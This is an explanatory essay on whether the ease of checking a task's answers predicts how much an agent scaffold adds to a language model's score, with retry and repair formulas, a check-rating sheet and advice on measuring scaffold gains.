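# Does the ease of checking a task predict how much an agent scaffold adds?

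## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A large language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An *agent scaffold* is software around the model that lets it act. The scaffold passes the model's requests to tools such as a command line or a web browser, returns the results, keeps a record of the work and controls when the work stops. A model usually scores higher on a test with a scaffold than without one, but the improvement varies greatly from task to task. One claim is that scaffolds add more when answers are easier to check. On this view, a scaffold adds a lot where a compiler, a proof checker or a set of tests can confirm an answer in seconds, and little where confirmation takes a laboratory, a physical trial or an expert's opinion.

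Suppose an engineer gives the same model two tasks. The first is to fix a bug in a function that handles dates, and the code comes with 200 tests that run in ten seconds. The model's first patch fixes leap years but breaks time zones. Two tests fail, the model finds the line in the test output, and its next patch passes every test. The other task is to design an experiment to show whether a new coating slows the rusting of steel. The model writes a sensible plan with controls, humidity levels and a sample size. If the humidity is too low for any rust to form in the planned month, only running the experiment would reveal it. The scaffold can send the plan back to the model ten times, but each time the model will have only its own text to work from.

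Much of the literature calls the scaffold a *harness*. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a model plus a harness and divides the harness into six parts: what the model sees, what goes into its limited working text, the loop that schedules its steps, the actions it can take, the store of saved work, and a layer that verifies and constrains. The *bare model* is the agent's model answering without tools or repeated attempts.

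A *check* is any procedure that separates right answers from wrong ones, at least partly. *Checkability* is how quickly and reliably such a procedure works for a given task, and how few resources it uses. A *run-time check* is one the agent can use before it submits, such as the 200 tests. The *grader* scores what the agent submits, and the agent may never see it. A programming benchmark can have an excellent grader but give the agent no run-time check if the test files stay hidden. Any check can err by passing a wrong answer (a *false accept*) or failing a right one (a *false reject*).

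### One pass through the loop

The simplest scaffold in common use is called ReAct. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, uses it for many of its measurements. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes how it works: the agent acts, sees the result and repeats. One pass on the date bug looks like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model the task, a list of tools and the record of everything done so far.
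2. The model replies with an action, for example a command that runs the tests.
3. The scaffold executes the command in an isolated copy of the code and captures the output.
4. The scaffold adds that output to the record: 198 tests passed, two failed, with the line at fault.
5. The model reads the record, writes a new patch and asks for the tests again.
6. The loop ends when the model declares the job done or the budget runs out, and the grader scores whatever the agent has submitted.

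The rusting experiment involves the same steps, but the model gets back only confirmation that a text file exists, which doesn't show whether the design will work.

Even when a check exists, its result has to reach the model. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five recent models in several scaffolds and coded 192 failure signals from matched runs on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks. The models began 180 of the 192 responses without prompting from the scaffold. The outcome usually depended on whether the scaffold returned the failure in a usable form. One scaffold, PI, sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 of its runs waited on a final command that never returned, so the model received no result from it.

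Adding machinery beyond the basic loop often helps less than one might expect. METR also uses a scaffold called Triframe, in which one copy of the model advises, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals. It compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, on two 2025 models. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat plain ReAct in 50.7% of statistical resamplings, which is close to chance. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% of them. All four scaffolds let the model run commands and read the results.

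### Gain, elicitation and headroom

*Scaffold gain* is a subtraction:

scaffold gain = score of the model with the scaffold − score of the same model on a stated baseline

The baseline for a scaffold's gain may be the bare model or a plainer scaffold, and the gain can't be interpreted unless the baseline is stated. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do in a test, and scaffold building is a large part of it. *Headroom* is the difference between the score shown and the best score the same model could reach with better elicitation. Nobody observes that best score directly, so every estimate of headroom is a guess based on lower scores.

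Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, use "elicitation" more narrowly, for a scaffold that makes a model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve now and then. They contrast it with *expansion*, where the scaffold brings new tasks within reach. To tell them apart they run each task many times and compare pass@1, the average success of a single attempt, with pass@k, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts. (A high pass@k is a *selection oracle* score: an agent reaches it in practice only if something picks out the right attempt as reliably as the grader would.)

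On LawBench, where the model predicts criminal charges from a case, a tuned scaffold raised pass@1 by 25.14 points over the original, but the advantage shrank to 3.00 points at 64 attempts. The original scaffold solved 53 tasks at least once, and the tuned one solved 49 of those plus seven others. Most of the pass@1 gain, 21.02 points, came from solving those 49 tasks more reliably.

The same result does not fit easily with any simple version of the checkability claim, because the model had no feedback on its answers while it worked on these legal cases. The tuned scaffold selected better reference material for it. Scores guided the tuning, but only before the test. Kim and colleagues also describe a question about a film's producer that needs two searches. The original scaffold repeated the question as its second search and never found the right page in 128 attempts. The tuned scaffold searched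 for the name found in the first search, reached the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. Again, the model did better because it had the information it needed, without any check on its answers.

### A strong form and a weak form

The strong form of the claim is that checkability alone predicts scaffold gain, so ranking tasks by how easily an agent can check its work also ranks them by how much a scaffold will add, whatever the model and scaffold. The weak form is that checkability is one predictor among several. If two tasks differ only in checkability, a scaffold should add more on the one that is easier to check, but the model, the scaffold's design and the headroom may each matter as much as checkability.

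Li and colleagues' results are evidence against the strong form of the claim. On the same 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 scored 57.14% in the OpenHands scaffold and 30.16% in PI, while GPT-6 Astra scored 49.21% and 60.32%. Each model's score without a scaffold cancels out when we compare its two gains. Claude therefore gained about 27 points more from OpenHands than from PI, and GPT gained about 11 points less, although the tasks were equally easy to check in both scaffolds. The percentages are noisy because they come from one run of each task, with only 63 tasks, but a 38-point swing is hard to explain as noise.

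Researchers have also proposed reasons for scaffold gains that have little to do with checks. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) lists the possibility that repeated calls increase a model's effective capacity, so that it would take a larger model to do the same computation in one call. Separately, an evaluation that counts only successes would miss much of what checks add. In the framework of *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), planning may help an agent finish a task, while verification may lower the rate at which wrong results pass as finished.

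The weak form is therefore the one worth testing, and the open question is how much weight checkability carries in it.

### Training and run time

The idea that checkable tasks favour AI is best known as a claim about training. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed the "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training an AI system to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He pointed out that some tasks, such as Sudoku puzzles, are far easier to check than to solve. Others, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much work to check as to do. Some are harder to check, such as proposing a new diet, which takes one sentence, while finding out whether the diet helps would take years.

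The argument relies on reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model makes attempts and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked. A procedure that checks answers can supply that reward. If the procedure is quick, accurate and easy to run many times (Wei lists five such properties), the model can make many attempts and learn a lot from each. People can also make a task easier to check by preparing something beforehand, such as an answer key or a thorough set of test cases. Wei expects a "jagged edge", with AI much stronger on tasks that are easy to verify.

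Andrej Karpathy's November 2025 essay *Verifiability* reaches much the same view from the history of computing. He argues that conventional programs automated tasks people could specify, while neural networks automate tasks people can verify, because a model can practise those tasks. Practice requires an environment that can be reset, allows many attempts and rewards each one automatically. For other tasks, developers have to hope that skill carries over from the ones the model practised, or use weaker methods such as imitation.

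Neither law is directly about scaffolds. The scaffold claim concerns run time, when training is over and the agent uses a check on a single task. Wei's main example, AlphaEvolve, also works at run time. It is a Google system that proposes a solution, scores it and proposes again, on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven unit hexagons. Wei describes it as guess-and-check and notes that its only aim is to solve the single problem at hand.

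*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) explicitly applies Karpathy's idea to run time, in a model of how much human effort AI-assisted work still needs. For novel work, effort per unit of work is ν(1 − αv), where ν is the share of the work that is novel, v is how far software can check the output (from 0 to 1) and α is the agent's rate of self-correction. Because α and v are multiplied, the agent saves effort on novel work only if software can check the output and the agent can act on the results. The model is theoretical and covers human effort, so it does not predict test scores.

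If a developer has trained a model for months on tasks with automatic tests, the bare model may already do well on them, leaving little room for a scaffold to help. Verifier's law would then predict a small scaffold gain where the run-time claim predicts a large one. The appendix of *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests, under the heading "Post-training ate the harness", that training inside a coding-agent loop may teach a model to search for the next step, recover from a failed one and recognise a good stopping point, all things a scaffold used to do. The paper presents this as a hypothesis for future work, and none of its experiments establish it.

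Developers' experience partly supports this. The Princeton and Stanford team behind SWE-agent, a 2024 coding scaffold, worked hard on special tools and interfaces for the model. They now write that much of this has become unnecessary, and offer a replacement of about 100 lines that scores over 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. The replacement drops the special tools and interfaces but still gives the model a command line, which lets it run tests. The result therefore does not show that a strong model can do without run-time checks.

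A way to check answers may be available only at run time or only during training. For example, a company may have a validator for its private file format. No model has practised on that format, but an agent can use the validator to correct its mistakes as it works. When the answer key to an exam is hidden from the agent, a developer can still train a model on thousands of the questions, but the agent has nothing to check its answers against during the exam.

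### Why outside feedback matters

The evidence that a check can make the difference between a gain and a loss goes back to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Earlier experiments had reported that models improved when prompted to review and revise their own answers. Huang and colleagues noticed that some of those experiments had used the benchmark's correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. In the terms above, the agent had the grader as a run-time check.

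They repeated the procedure with and without the correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with the answers and fell to 74.7% after two rounds without them. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, it rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the answers and fell to 41.8% without them. The multiple-choice gain is weak evidence of correction, since being told which choices are wrong would help even someone guessing at random. On GSM8K, a scaffold in which copies of a model debate each other scored 83.0% with nine responses, while a plain majority vote over nine responses scored 88.2%. Some of the apparent benefit of correction therefore comes from making more attempts.

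Later work narrowed the finding. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) showed that revision without outside feedback helps on some tasks, most consistently on logic puzzles whose answers a model can verify for itself. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) found both gains and losses across 29 open-weight models.

Zhang's accounting shows where a check enters. Let A be the share of answers that are right at first, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and h the share of right answers that revision spoils. Then

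change in accuracy = (1 − A) × r − A × h

Llama-3.1-8B started at 17.4% on GSM8K, repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19.1% of its right ones, for a gain of 25.5 points. A model that started at 95% with the same two rates would lose about 16 points. A reliable run-time check pushes h towards zero, because the agent keeps any answer that passes. The gain is then close to (1 − A) × r, which cannot be negative but is still small for a model that is nearly always right, or for one that can detect its errors but not fix them. Even with a perfect check, the gain depends on the model as well as the task.

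### The claim as advice to builders

Guo and colleagues present the run-time claim as advice on where to focus effort. They call a check an "oracle". When a task has a strong oracle, such as the builds and unit tests in software, they recommend verifier loops and repair cycles, which use each failure as evidence for the next attempt. When the oracle is weak or arrives late, as in scientific research or medicine, they recommend tracking the source of each piece of evidence and adding intermediate reviews and human approval.

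Guo and colleagues make a design argument and attach no measured gain to either recommendation. Only two of the six task properties in their mapping concern checks; the others include long tasks, irreversible actions and situations that the agent can see only in part. Their advice to put effort into evidence and review when checks are weak also does not show that a scaffold adds little there, which is half of the checkability claim. An agent that writes literature reviews with a search tool and a record of its sources may do far better than a bare model that cannot look anything up, even though judging the finished review takes an expert several days.

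## Rating how checkable a task is and estimating the gain

Labels such as "easy to check" are too coarse to predict how many points a scaffold will add. Two programming tasks may both come with tests, but one set may cover every requirement and the other only a few. A usable estimate starts from the check the agent will have and how often the model succeeds without it.

### A rating sheet

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on. People agree on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, a developer can check many solutions at once, the check's result closely matches the solution's quality, and that result is a graded score rather than a pass or fail. Karpathy requires the environment to be resettable, efficient and rewardable.

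Not all of this matters equally at run time. A developer may need to check thousands of solutions in parallel, but an agent with one task rarely needs more than a few dozen checks. A graded score still helps because the agent can keep the better of two wrong drafts. Resetting here means undoing a failed attempt, which isn't always possible. The agent can restore a folder of code in a second, but it can't recall an email or recover a tissue sample it has used up.

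Both lists assume that whoever runs the training has the check. An agent often doesn't, so a sheet for run time has to begin there:

1. Can the agent run the check before it submits, and can it undo a failed attempt?
2. How long does one check take, and what does it cost?
3. How often does the check pass a wrong answer?
4. How often does it fail a right one?
5. How much of the requirement does it cover?
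6. Does a failure show where the error is?

Question 2 limits the number of attempts, and question 6 affects how well the model can repair a rejected answer. Questions 3 and 4 can't be answered firmly if experts disagree about what a right answer is, so Wei's first property belongs on the sheet too.

Questions 3 and 5 have to be considered together. Suppose recalculating a spreadsheet exposes every broken reference, and broken references make up 30% of a model's spreadsheet errors. The other 70%, such as a wrong tax rate or a missing row, don't show up on recalculation. The check then has a false-accept rate of 70% for the task as a whole, although its rate for broken references alone is zero.

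*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports measured error rates for one common check, a language model that judges answers. On competition mathematics, a judge picked at random from eight accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. The other entries below are rough judgements about typical tasks.

| Check | Usable before submitting? | Time per check | Passes wrong answers | Fails right answers | Share of requirement covered | Locates the error? |
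|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Yes | Seconds | Often, since most wrong programs compile | Almost never | Small | Yes, by line |
| Proof checker | Yes | Seconds to minutes | Almost never, for the theorem as written | Rarely, if the proof is fully formal | All of the written theorem | Yes, by step |
| Visible tests | Yes | Seconds to minutes | Depends on the tests | Rarely | Medium | Yes, by test |
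| Hidden tests | No | Not available | Less often than visible tests | Sometimes | Large | No |
| Spreadsheet recalculation | Yes | Seconds | Often | Almost never | Small | Partly, by cell |
| Source lookup | Yes, with a search tool | Minutes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Statements of fact only | Yes, by statement |
| Model judge with rubric | Yes, if the agent has the rubric | Seconds | About half the time on mathematics | About 7% on mathematics | Whatever the rubric lists | Partly |
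| Laboratory assay | Rarely | Days to weeks | Sometimes | Sometimes | The measured property only | Rarely |

An evaluator can replace these judgements with measurements by running the check on answers already known to be right or wrong. Even if a check rejects all 20 wrong answers in a sample, its false-accept rate could still be as high as 14% (a 95% upper bound). The wrong answers should also come from the model under test, because the false-accept rate can differ between models. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early small model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

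### Easy to grade, hard to check

GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The grader compares one letter with an answer key, which is instant and takes almost no compute. The agent never sees the key, so it can only work through the question again, look up a fact or ask another model, and these checks are all far less reliable than the key.

Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, calls such a key "privileged information" and argues that without it, checking the answer to a competition mathematics problem is almost as hard as solving the problem, because the final answer is short and most of the evidence lies in the derivation. Iyengar's GPQA results show how well an agent can do when it has to rely on model judges. With answers from Llama-3.1-70B and a single judge call per answer, the agent would return a right answer about 57% of the time on average, even with unlimited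 attempts. A majority vote over nine calls raised that ceiling to 64%.

GPQA rates near the top for how easy it is to check during grading but near the bottom for how easy it is to check at run time, and only the run-time rating matters for how much a check can add.

An agent can sometimes build part of the missing check. Kim describes an agent that writes test cases from a task's instructions and then searches for code that passes them. He also notes that a problem may be hard to check as a whole while its subproblems are easy to check. On a multiple-choice chemistry question, the agent may be unable to confirm its answer, but it can run the arithmetic behind it. The task would then be rated as having a usable check that covers a small share of the requirement.

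### A model of retrying

Suppose an agent makes up to k attempts at a task and submits the first one its check accepts. Each attempt is right with chance p. The check accepts a right answer with chance t (the true-accept rate) and a wrong answer with chance f (the false-accept rate). If the check rejects all k attempts, the agent submits nothing.

An attempt is right and accepted with chance pt, and wrong and accepted with chance (1 − p)f. The chance that the check accepts it at all is

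A = pt + (1 − p)f

(In the revision formula of the previous section, A stood for the share of answers that were right at first. Here it is the acceptance chance.) For the agent to deliver a right answer on attempt j, the check must have rejected the j − 1 attempts before it, and attempt j must be both right and accepted. That has chance (1 − A)^(j − 1) × pt. Adding these chances for j = 1 to k gives

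chance of delivering a right answer = (pt / A) × (1 − (1 − A)^k)

The factor pt/A is the share of accepted answers that are right. The other factor is the chance that the check accepts an answer within k attempts. Iyengar proves the same formula for an agent that picks at random among its accepted answers.

For a model that is right 30% of the time on a single attempt, the formula gives:

| Check | t | f | Attempts allowed | Right answers delivered |
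|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.0 | 0 | 5 | 83% |
| Perfect but slow | 1.0 | 0 | 2 | 51% |
| Fails a fifth of right answers | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 75% |
| Passes a fifth of wrong answers | 1.0 | 0.2 | 5 | 64% |
| Poor | 0.8 | 0.4 | 5 | 45% |
| Uninformative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 29% |

A reliable laboratory test is like the "perfect but slow" check. It makes no mistakes, but the project has time for only two rounds, and this limit removes 32 of the 53 points that five attempts would have added. The uninformative check does slightly worse than a single attempt because 3% of the time it rejects all five answers and the agent submits nothing.

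False accepts do more lasting damage than false rejects because they cap the success rate, however many attempts the agent makes. An agent that wrongly rejects a good answer can produce another one, so with a check that fails a fifth of right answers, the success rate rises from 75% at five attempts to 94% at ten. With a check that passes a fifth of wrong answers, it rises only from 64% to 68%. That is its ceiling, pt/A, which does not depend on k. The spreadsheet check from earlier, with f = 0.7, reaches its ceiling of 38% within five attempts.

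With one attempt, the formula reduces to pt, so a check that ever rejects a right answer lowers the score. Iyengar saw this with a software agent. At one attempt per issue, using a model to filter patches before submission cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

An agent that retries until something passes needs 1/A attempts on average, as *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives. With p = 0.30, that is 3.3 attempts under the perfect check and 1.9 under the poor one. The poor check needs fewer attempts only because it also accepts wrong answers, which make up 54% of what it accepts. Small error rates add up when a job has many steps with a check on each. If 2% of accepted steps are wrong, a 20-step job contains at least one wrong step 33% of the time.

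### The baseline

How much a check adds depends heavily on how good the model already is. With a perfect check and five attempts, a model that is right 5% of the time rises to 23%, a gain of 18 points. A model at 30% gains 53 points, and a model at 90% gains only the remaining 10. With five attempts, the gain is largest when the model is right about a third of the time.

A new model can change how tasks rank by scaffold gain, even if every check stays the same, because a higher baseline score leaves less room for improvement. A coding task that last year's model scored 30% on without the scaffold, and this year's scores 90% on, would drop from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom. A small gain on a very checkable task is evidence against the claim that checkability predicts gain only if the baseline left room for a large one.

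### Where the model is too optimistic

The formula treats every attempt as an independent draw with the same p. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which the average doesn't show. Suppose a model averages 30% because it solves half the tasks 60% of the time and never solves the other half. Five attempts with a perfect check then give a success rate of 49%, while the formula predicts 83%.

Iyengar found a gap of about this size. On average, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a problem from MATH, a set of competition problems, 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would have a 96% chance of including a right answer. The chance calculated from the measured solve rates is 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

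Software agents show the same shortfall. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, compares published results on SWE-bench Verified with what independent attempts would give. Verdent solved 76.1% of issues in one attempt and 81.2% within three, against a predicted 98.6%. Between one attempt and five, USEagent rose from 33.2% to 49.5% (predicted 86.7%) and OpenHands from 26.8% to 44.1% (predicted 79.0%).

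Yang attributes Verdent's gap to contamination, in which the failed attempt stays in the model's working text and misleads the next one. His contamination model reproduces the 81.2% almost exactly, but this is weak support because he chose its 11% success rate for later attempts to match that one number. Difficulty alone would produce the same pattern, because the issues left after a failed attempt are mostly the hard ones. Yang gives that explanation for USEagent and OpenHands, which started each attempt afresh.

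The error rates t and f also vary between tasks. Iyengar used average judge error rates to predict how much nine judge calls would add over one on GPQA. At 64 attempts, the predicted gain was 10.0 points and the real gain was 4.8. The judges' accuracy changed with the difficulty of the question, which the averages did not capture. Attempts can also share errors, so that the same plausible mistake keeps recurring and passing the check.

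For these reasons, the formula's result is best treated as an upper estimate. A small pilot improves the estimate considerably. The evaluator runs the model several times on each task in a sample, calculates p and applies the formula for each task, then averages the results. Iyengar's planning method, which uses such a pilot, chose a split of a fixed budget between attempts, models and checks that scored within 0.8 points of the best split on held-out tasks. Its forecasts of the score were less accurate, and a simple fitted curve did better for some ways of selecting an answer.

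### Repair instead of retry

Retrying discards the rejected answer, while repair keeps it and has the model fix what the check found. The revision formula from the previous section used a single repair rate. Splitting that rate in two shows where the check enters, because a loop can fix only the errors it notices:

repair gain = (share wrong × catch rate × fix rate) − (share right × share of right answers the loop breaks)

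The catch rate is 1 − f. The fix rate depends on the model and on whether the failed check shows where the error is. The loop turns a right answer into a wrong one when the check wrongly rejects it and the revision introduces an error.

If a check catches 90% of wrong answers, the model fixes half of those, and the loop breaks 5% of right answers, then a starting accuracy of 30% rises by 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.50 − 0.30 × 0.05, or 30 percentage points. With the same check and loop, and the model still fixing half of the errors caught, a starting accuracy of 90% doesn't change, because 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.50 − 0.90 × 0.05 is zero.

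Whether repair beats a fresh attempt may depend on the model. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (Rykhtik, 2026) tested two small models on 72 short Python, SQL and shell tasks, with visible checks for the agent and hidden tests for grading. On Ornith 1.5 9B, the checks caught 18 of 35 wrong first answers, of which a fresh attempt fixed six and a repair attempt fixed one. On Gemma 4 E4B, they caught 23 of 32, of which a fresh attempt fixed five and a repair attempt fixed six. None of the differences was statistically significant. With both models, neither method could fix errors that the checks missed, so even if every second attempt had succeeded, Ornith would have solved only 76.4% of the tasks.

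### The share of headroom captured

Because the baseline has such a strong effect, the raw gain is a poor way to compare checks across tasks. A better measure asks how much of the improvement available from several attempts the check actually delivers:

share of headroom captured = (score with selection − single attempt) / (selection oracle − single attempt)

This section uses the selection oracle, the pass@k score from the previous section, in place of the unknown best score. In the retry example, the poor check captures (45 − 30) / (83 − 30), or 28%, of the possible gain, and the uninformative check's share is slightly negative.

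Suppose a model scores 85% on one task with a single attempt, 89% with selection and 90% with the oracle. On another it scores 30%, 38% and 70%. Selection adds more on the second task, 8 points against 4, but captures only 20% of the headroom there, compared with 80% on the first. If the claim about checkability is right, the effect should be clearer in the share of headroom captured than in the gain.

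In Iyengar's MATH results, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 27% of problems on a single attempt, and majority voting levelled off near 43%. With very many attempts, at least one was right on 98% of problems (the oracle score), so voting captured about 23% of the headroom. The oracle score keeps rising with k, the number of attempts, so the captured share means little unless k is stated.

Stopping early can also badly distort the measure. Rykhtik's agents stopped as soon as the visible checks accepted an answer. When the checks accepted a wrong answer, the oracle had no later answer to pick, so its score equals the agent's and the share comes out at 100%, even though the checks accepted a wrong first answer from Ornith on 17 of the 72 tasks. Computing the oracle's score requires running all k attempts on every task, including those where the agent would have stopped.

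The share can also exceed 100%. A test's error message may lead the model to an answer it would never have produced in independent attempts, and a better search may reach a page that the plain scaffold never finds, as in the film-producer question. In those cases the scaffold does more than select, but we can't tell from the share alone what else it does.

### A single number for predicting the gain

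Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Agent Harnesses via Effective Feedback Compute*, look for one number that predicts when extra computation during a task will help. They argue that token and tool-call counts are poor predictors because these measure resource use, and they propose counting useful feedback instead.

Each time the agent acts, receives a result and updates its state, the event is scored from 0 to 1 on four factors: how informative the result is, how reliable the evidence behind it is, whether it is relevant and new, and whether the agent keeps it for later decisions. The event's value is 10 times the product of the four scores, and the run's total is its *effective feedback compute*. For example, an event with scores of 0.8, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 adds 3.6. A test result that never gets back to the model adds nothing, however good the test is, because one of its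 scores is zero.

They then divide the total by the demands of the task:

task demand = L × H × S × (1 + N) × (1 − V)

L is the number of steps needed, H the ambiguity about which tool to use, S the amount of information the agent must keep track of, N the noise in what it observes, and V how far reliable checks cover the task. Raising V from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the demand to a fifth, so the same feedback goes five times as far. (At V = 1 the demand is zero and the ratio has no value, so the formula cannot hold for a perfectly checkable task.)

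The team fitted a curve to predict the failure rate from each candidate number, then compared the curves by R². An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing the average failure rate, and a negative value means worse than that. The prospective test in the table used new runs collected after the team had finalized its method.

| Predictor | Synthetic tasks | Real benchmark runs | Prospective test |
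|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 0.33 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| Tool calls | 0.42 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Earlier model with several variables | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Effective feedback | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Effective feedback ÷ task demand | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

In a separate experiment on synthetic tasks, Zhang and colleagues held tokens, tool calls and cost fixed and changed only the quality of the feedback. Better feedback raised success from 27% to 90%. This is strong evidence that feedback can matter more than spending, although the team designed the tasks and both kinds of feedback.

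The study's evidence about checkability is limited in three ways. First, the checkability score is computed from the record of a run, so nobody can use it to rank tasks before running an agent on them. Second, the score overlaps with success. On real benchmarks, a step whose tests pass gets a status weight of 1.00, a failed assertion 0.42 and a crash 0.12. The final grade is not an input, but a run whose tests pass is likely to succeed, so part of the high R² may come from measuring nearly the same thing twice. Third, the study kept only benchmark tasks with an automatic grader and useful intermediate results, which leaves out the essays, experiments and designs for which the claim predicts a small gain.

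The details also support the weak form of the claim more than the strong one. In the synthetic tasks, better routing to the right tool raised feedback per unit of cost by 0.28, stronger checking by 0.22 and better memory by 0.20. Fitting the weights in the demand formula to a mixed set of tasks gave more weight to tool ambiguity and a smaller correction to check coverage. With the original equal weights, dividing by demand made predictions worse than leaving it out (0.53 against 0.70). On software issues, the scaffold that answers in one pass was among the most efficient, even though the task comes with tests.

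### When checking is harder than producing

Checking an answer is often no easier than producing it, though the claim seems to assume that it is. Wei points out that checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and that following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing a new one.

Producing a large number with exactly two prime factors is a cleaner example of a task that is easier to do than to check. Anyone with a computer can do it by multiplying two large primes, but confirming it from the product alone may require finding those primes, and no fast way to do that is known for ordinary computers. Checking is harder because the checker has to handle whatever number arrives, while the producer needs only one that works and can choose an easy one.

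Agents that write their own checks can wrongly reject valid solutions. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write checking programs for 222 agent tasks and ran the programs on 4,993 hidden cases. The best model overall, GPT-6 Astra, rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of valid ones. All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. In one task, where a customer-service agent had to process a credit-card request, the checking program rejected all nine valid solutions because the model's list of allowed tools left out a harmless lookup.

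Such errors don't fall at random. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a task. An agent that relied on such a program would never submit anything, however many attempts it made. With GPT-6 Astra's rates, p = 0.30 and five attempts, the retry formula would give 63% only if the errors were random.

The objection is right that we can't assume checking takes little effort, but this weakens the run-time claim less than it first appears to. The retry formula depends on error rates and the number of attempts, not on whether checking takes less effort than producing. A check that takes more effort only uses up budget that could have gone to more attempts. Suppose a single attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.30, the check is perfect, and the budget covers six attempts if checking uses none of it. The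 agent then scores 88%. If each check uses as much of the budget as an attempt, only three attempts fit and the agent scores 66%, still more than twice the score of a single attempt.

The agent can also choose an answer that is easy to check. If asked for a number with exactly two large prime factors, it can provide the factors too, so that checking takes one multiplication. A scaffold can require this kind of evidence, such as a source for every statement of fact, a formal proof with every theorem, or a test with every bug report. The essay that takes days to check may take an hour if each statement comes with the passage that supports it.

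That remedy doesn't work when the requirement is that something be absent. It is easy to confirm that a program has a security hole by running the attack, but confirming that it has none would require ruling out every possible attack. An agent that looks for holes can therefore have an excellent run-time check, while an agent that has to write secure code may have only a weak one, even on the same program.

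## Measuring what a scaffold adds and how much of it comes from checking

The retry and repair formulas estimate a gain before anyone runs the agent. Measuring the gain takes two runs of the same model that differ only in the scaffold. Other things often differ too, and some change the score more than a check does.

### Setting up the comparison

The baseline and scaffold runs must first use the same model, which a matching name doesn't guarantee. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on nine benchmarks, found that some providers replace a model's weights without changing its name, and that a reseller may serve a compressed version under the same name. An evaluator who runs the baseline in March and the scaffold in May may therefore have tested two different models. The reasoning setting, which controls how much a model writes to itself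 before answering, must also match. Raising it for both runs doesn't guarantee the model's best score, since the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of the 36 combinations that Kapoor and colleagues compared.

The choice of baseline determines what the gain includes:

| Baseline | What the gain includes | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | Tools, information, memory, extra attempts and checks together | Questions that a model can answer in text from what it has |
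| Simple loop, such as ReAct | Planning, specialised tools, better memory and extra checks | Tasks that nobody can do without acting |
| Generalist agent | Whatever comes from fitting the scaffold to one kind of task | Deciding whether a specialised scaffold is worth building |

A bare model cannot reach a server to repair it, so it scores zero on such a task, and the scaffold's gain over it equals the scaffold's own score. In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues at MIT reanalysed the leaderboard's data and measured scaffolds against a generalist agent that already had tools. They note that many of the scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline without tools.

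Token budgets should match too, because a scaffold usually reads and writes much more text than its baseline, and extra attempts can raise a score on their own. An evaluator can use the scaffold's token budget to generate repeated baseline answers and take a majority vote. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a majority vote over repeated answers beat the debating models. Vats and Golev found in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (ICML 2026) that one scaffold could use up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared providers by output tokens because providers count and bill stored input differently.

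Agents don't give the same answer every time, so one run per task is rarely enough. Even when the total score is stable, results on individual questions can change. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) reports that four complete runs of Leni, a commercial AI analyst for office work, got 44, 43, 43 and 43 right on the same 53 questions. The two closest runs differed on five questions, each right in one run and wrong in the other.

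Repeated runs reduce this kind of noise but not the noise from having few tasks. With 50 tasks and a pass rate near 50%, the standard error of a score is about 7 points, even if every task always gives the same result. Starace attempted each question three times and calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole questions. Resampling individual attempts would have treated them as independent questions and made the results look more certain than they were. Running both scaffolds on the same tasks also helps, since an unusually hard set of tasks then lowers both scores.

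The tasks used to score a scaffold should not be used to build it. Kapoor and colleagues found that a scaffold distributed with TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, contained real benchmark tasks among its worked examples. They learned this only after paying for the runs, and had to exclude the scaffold from their analysis.

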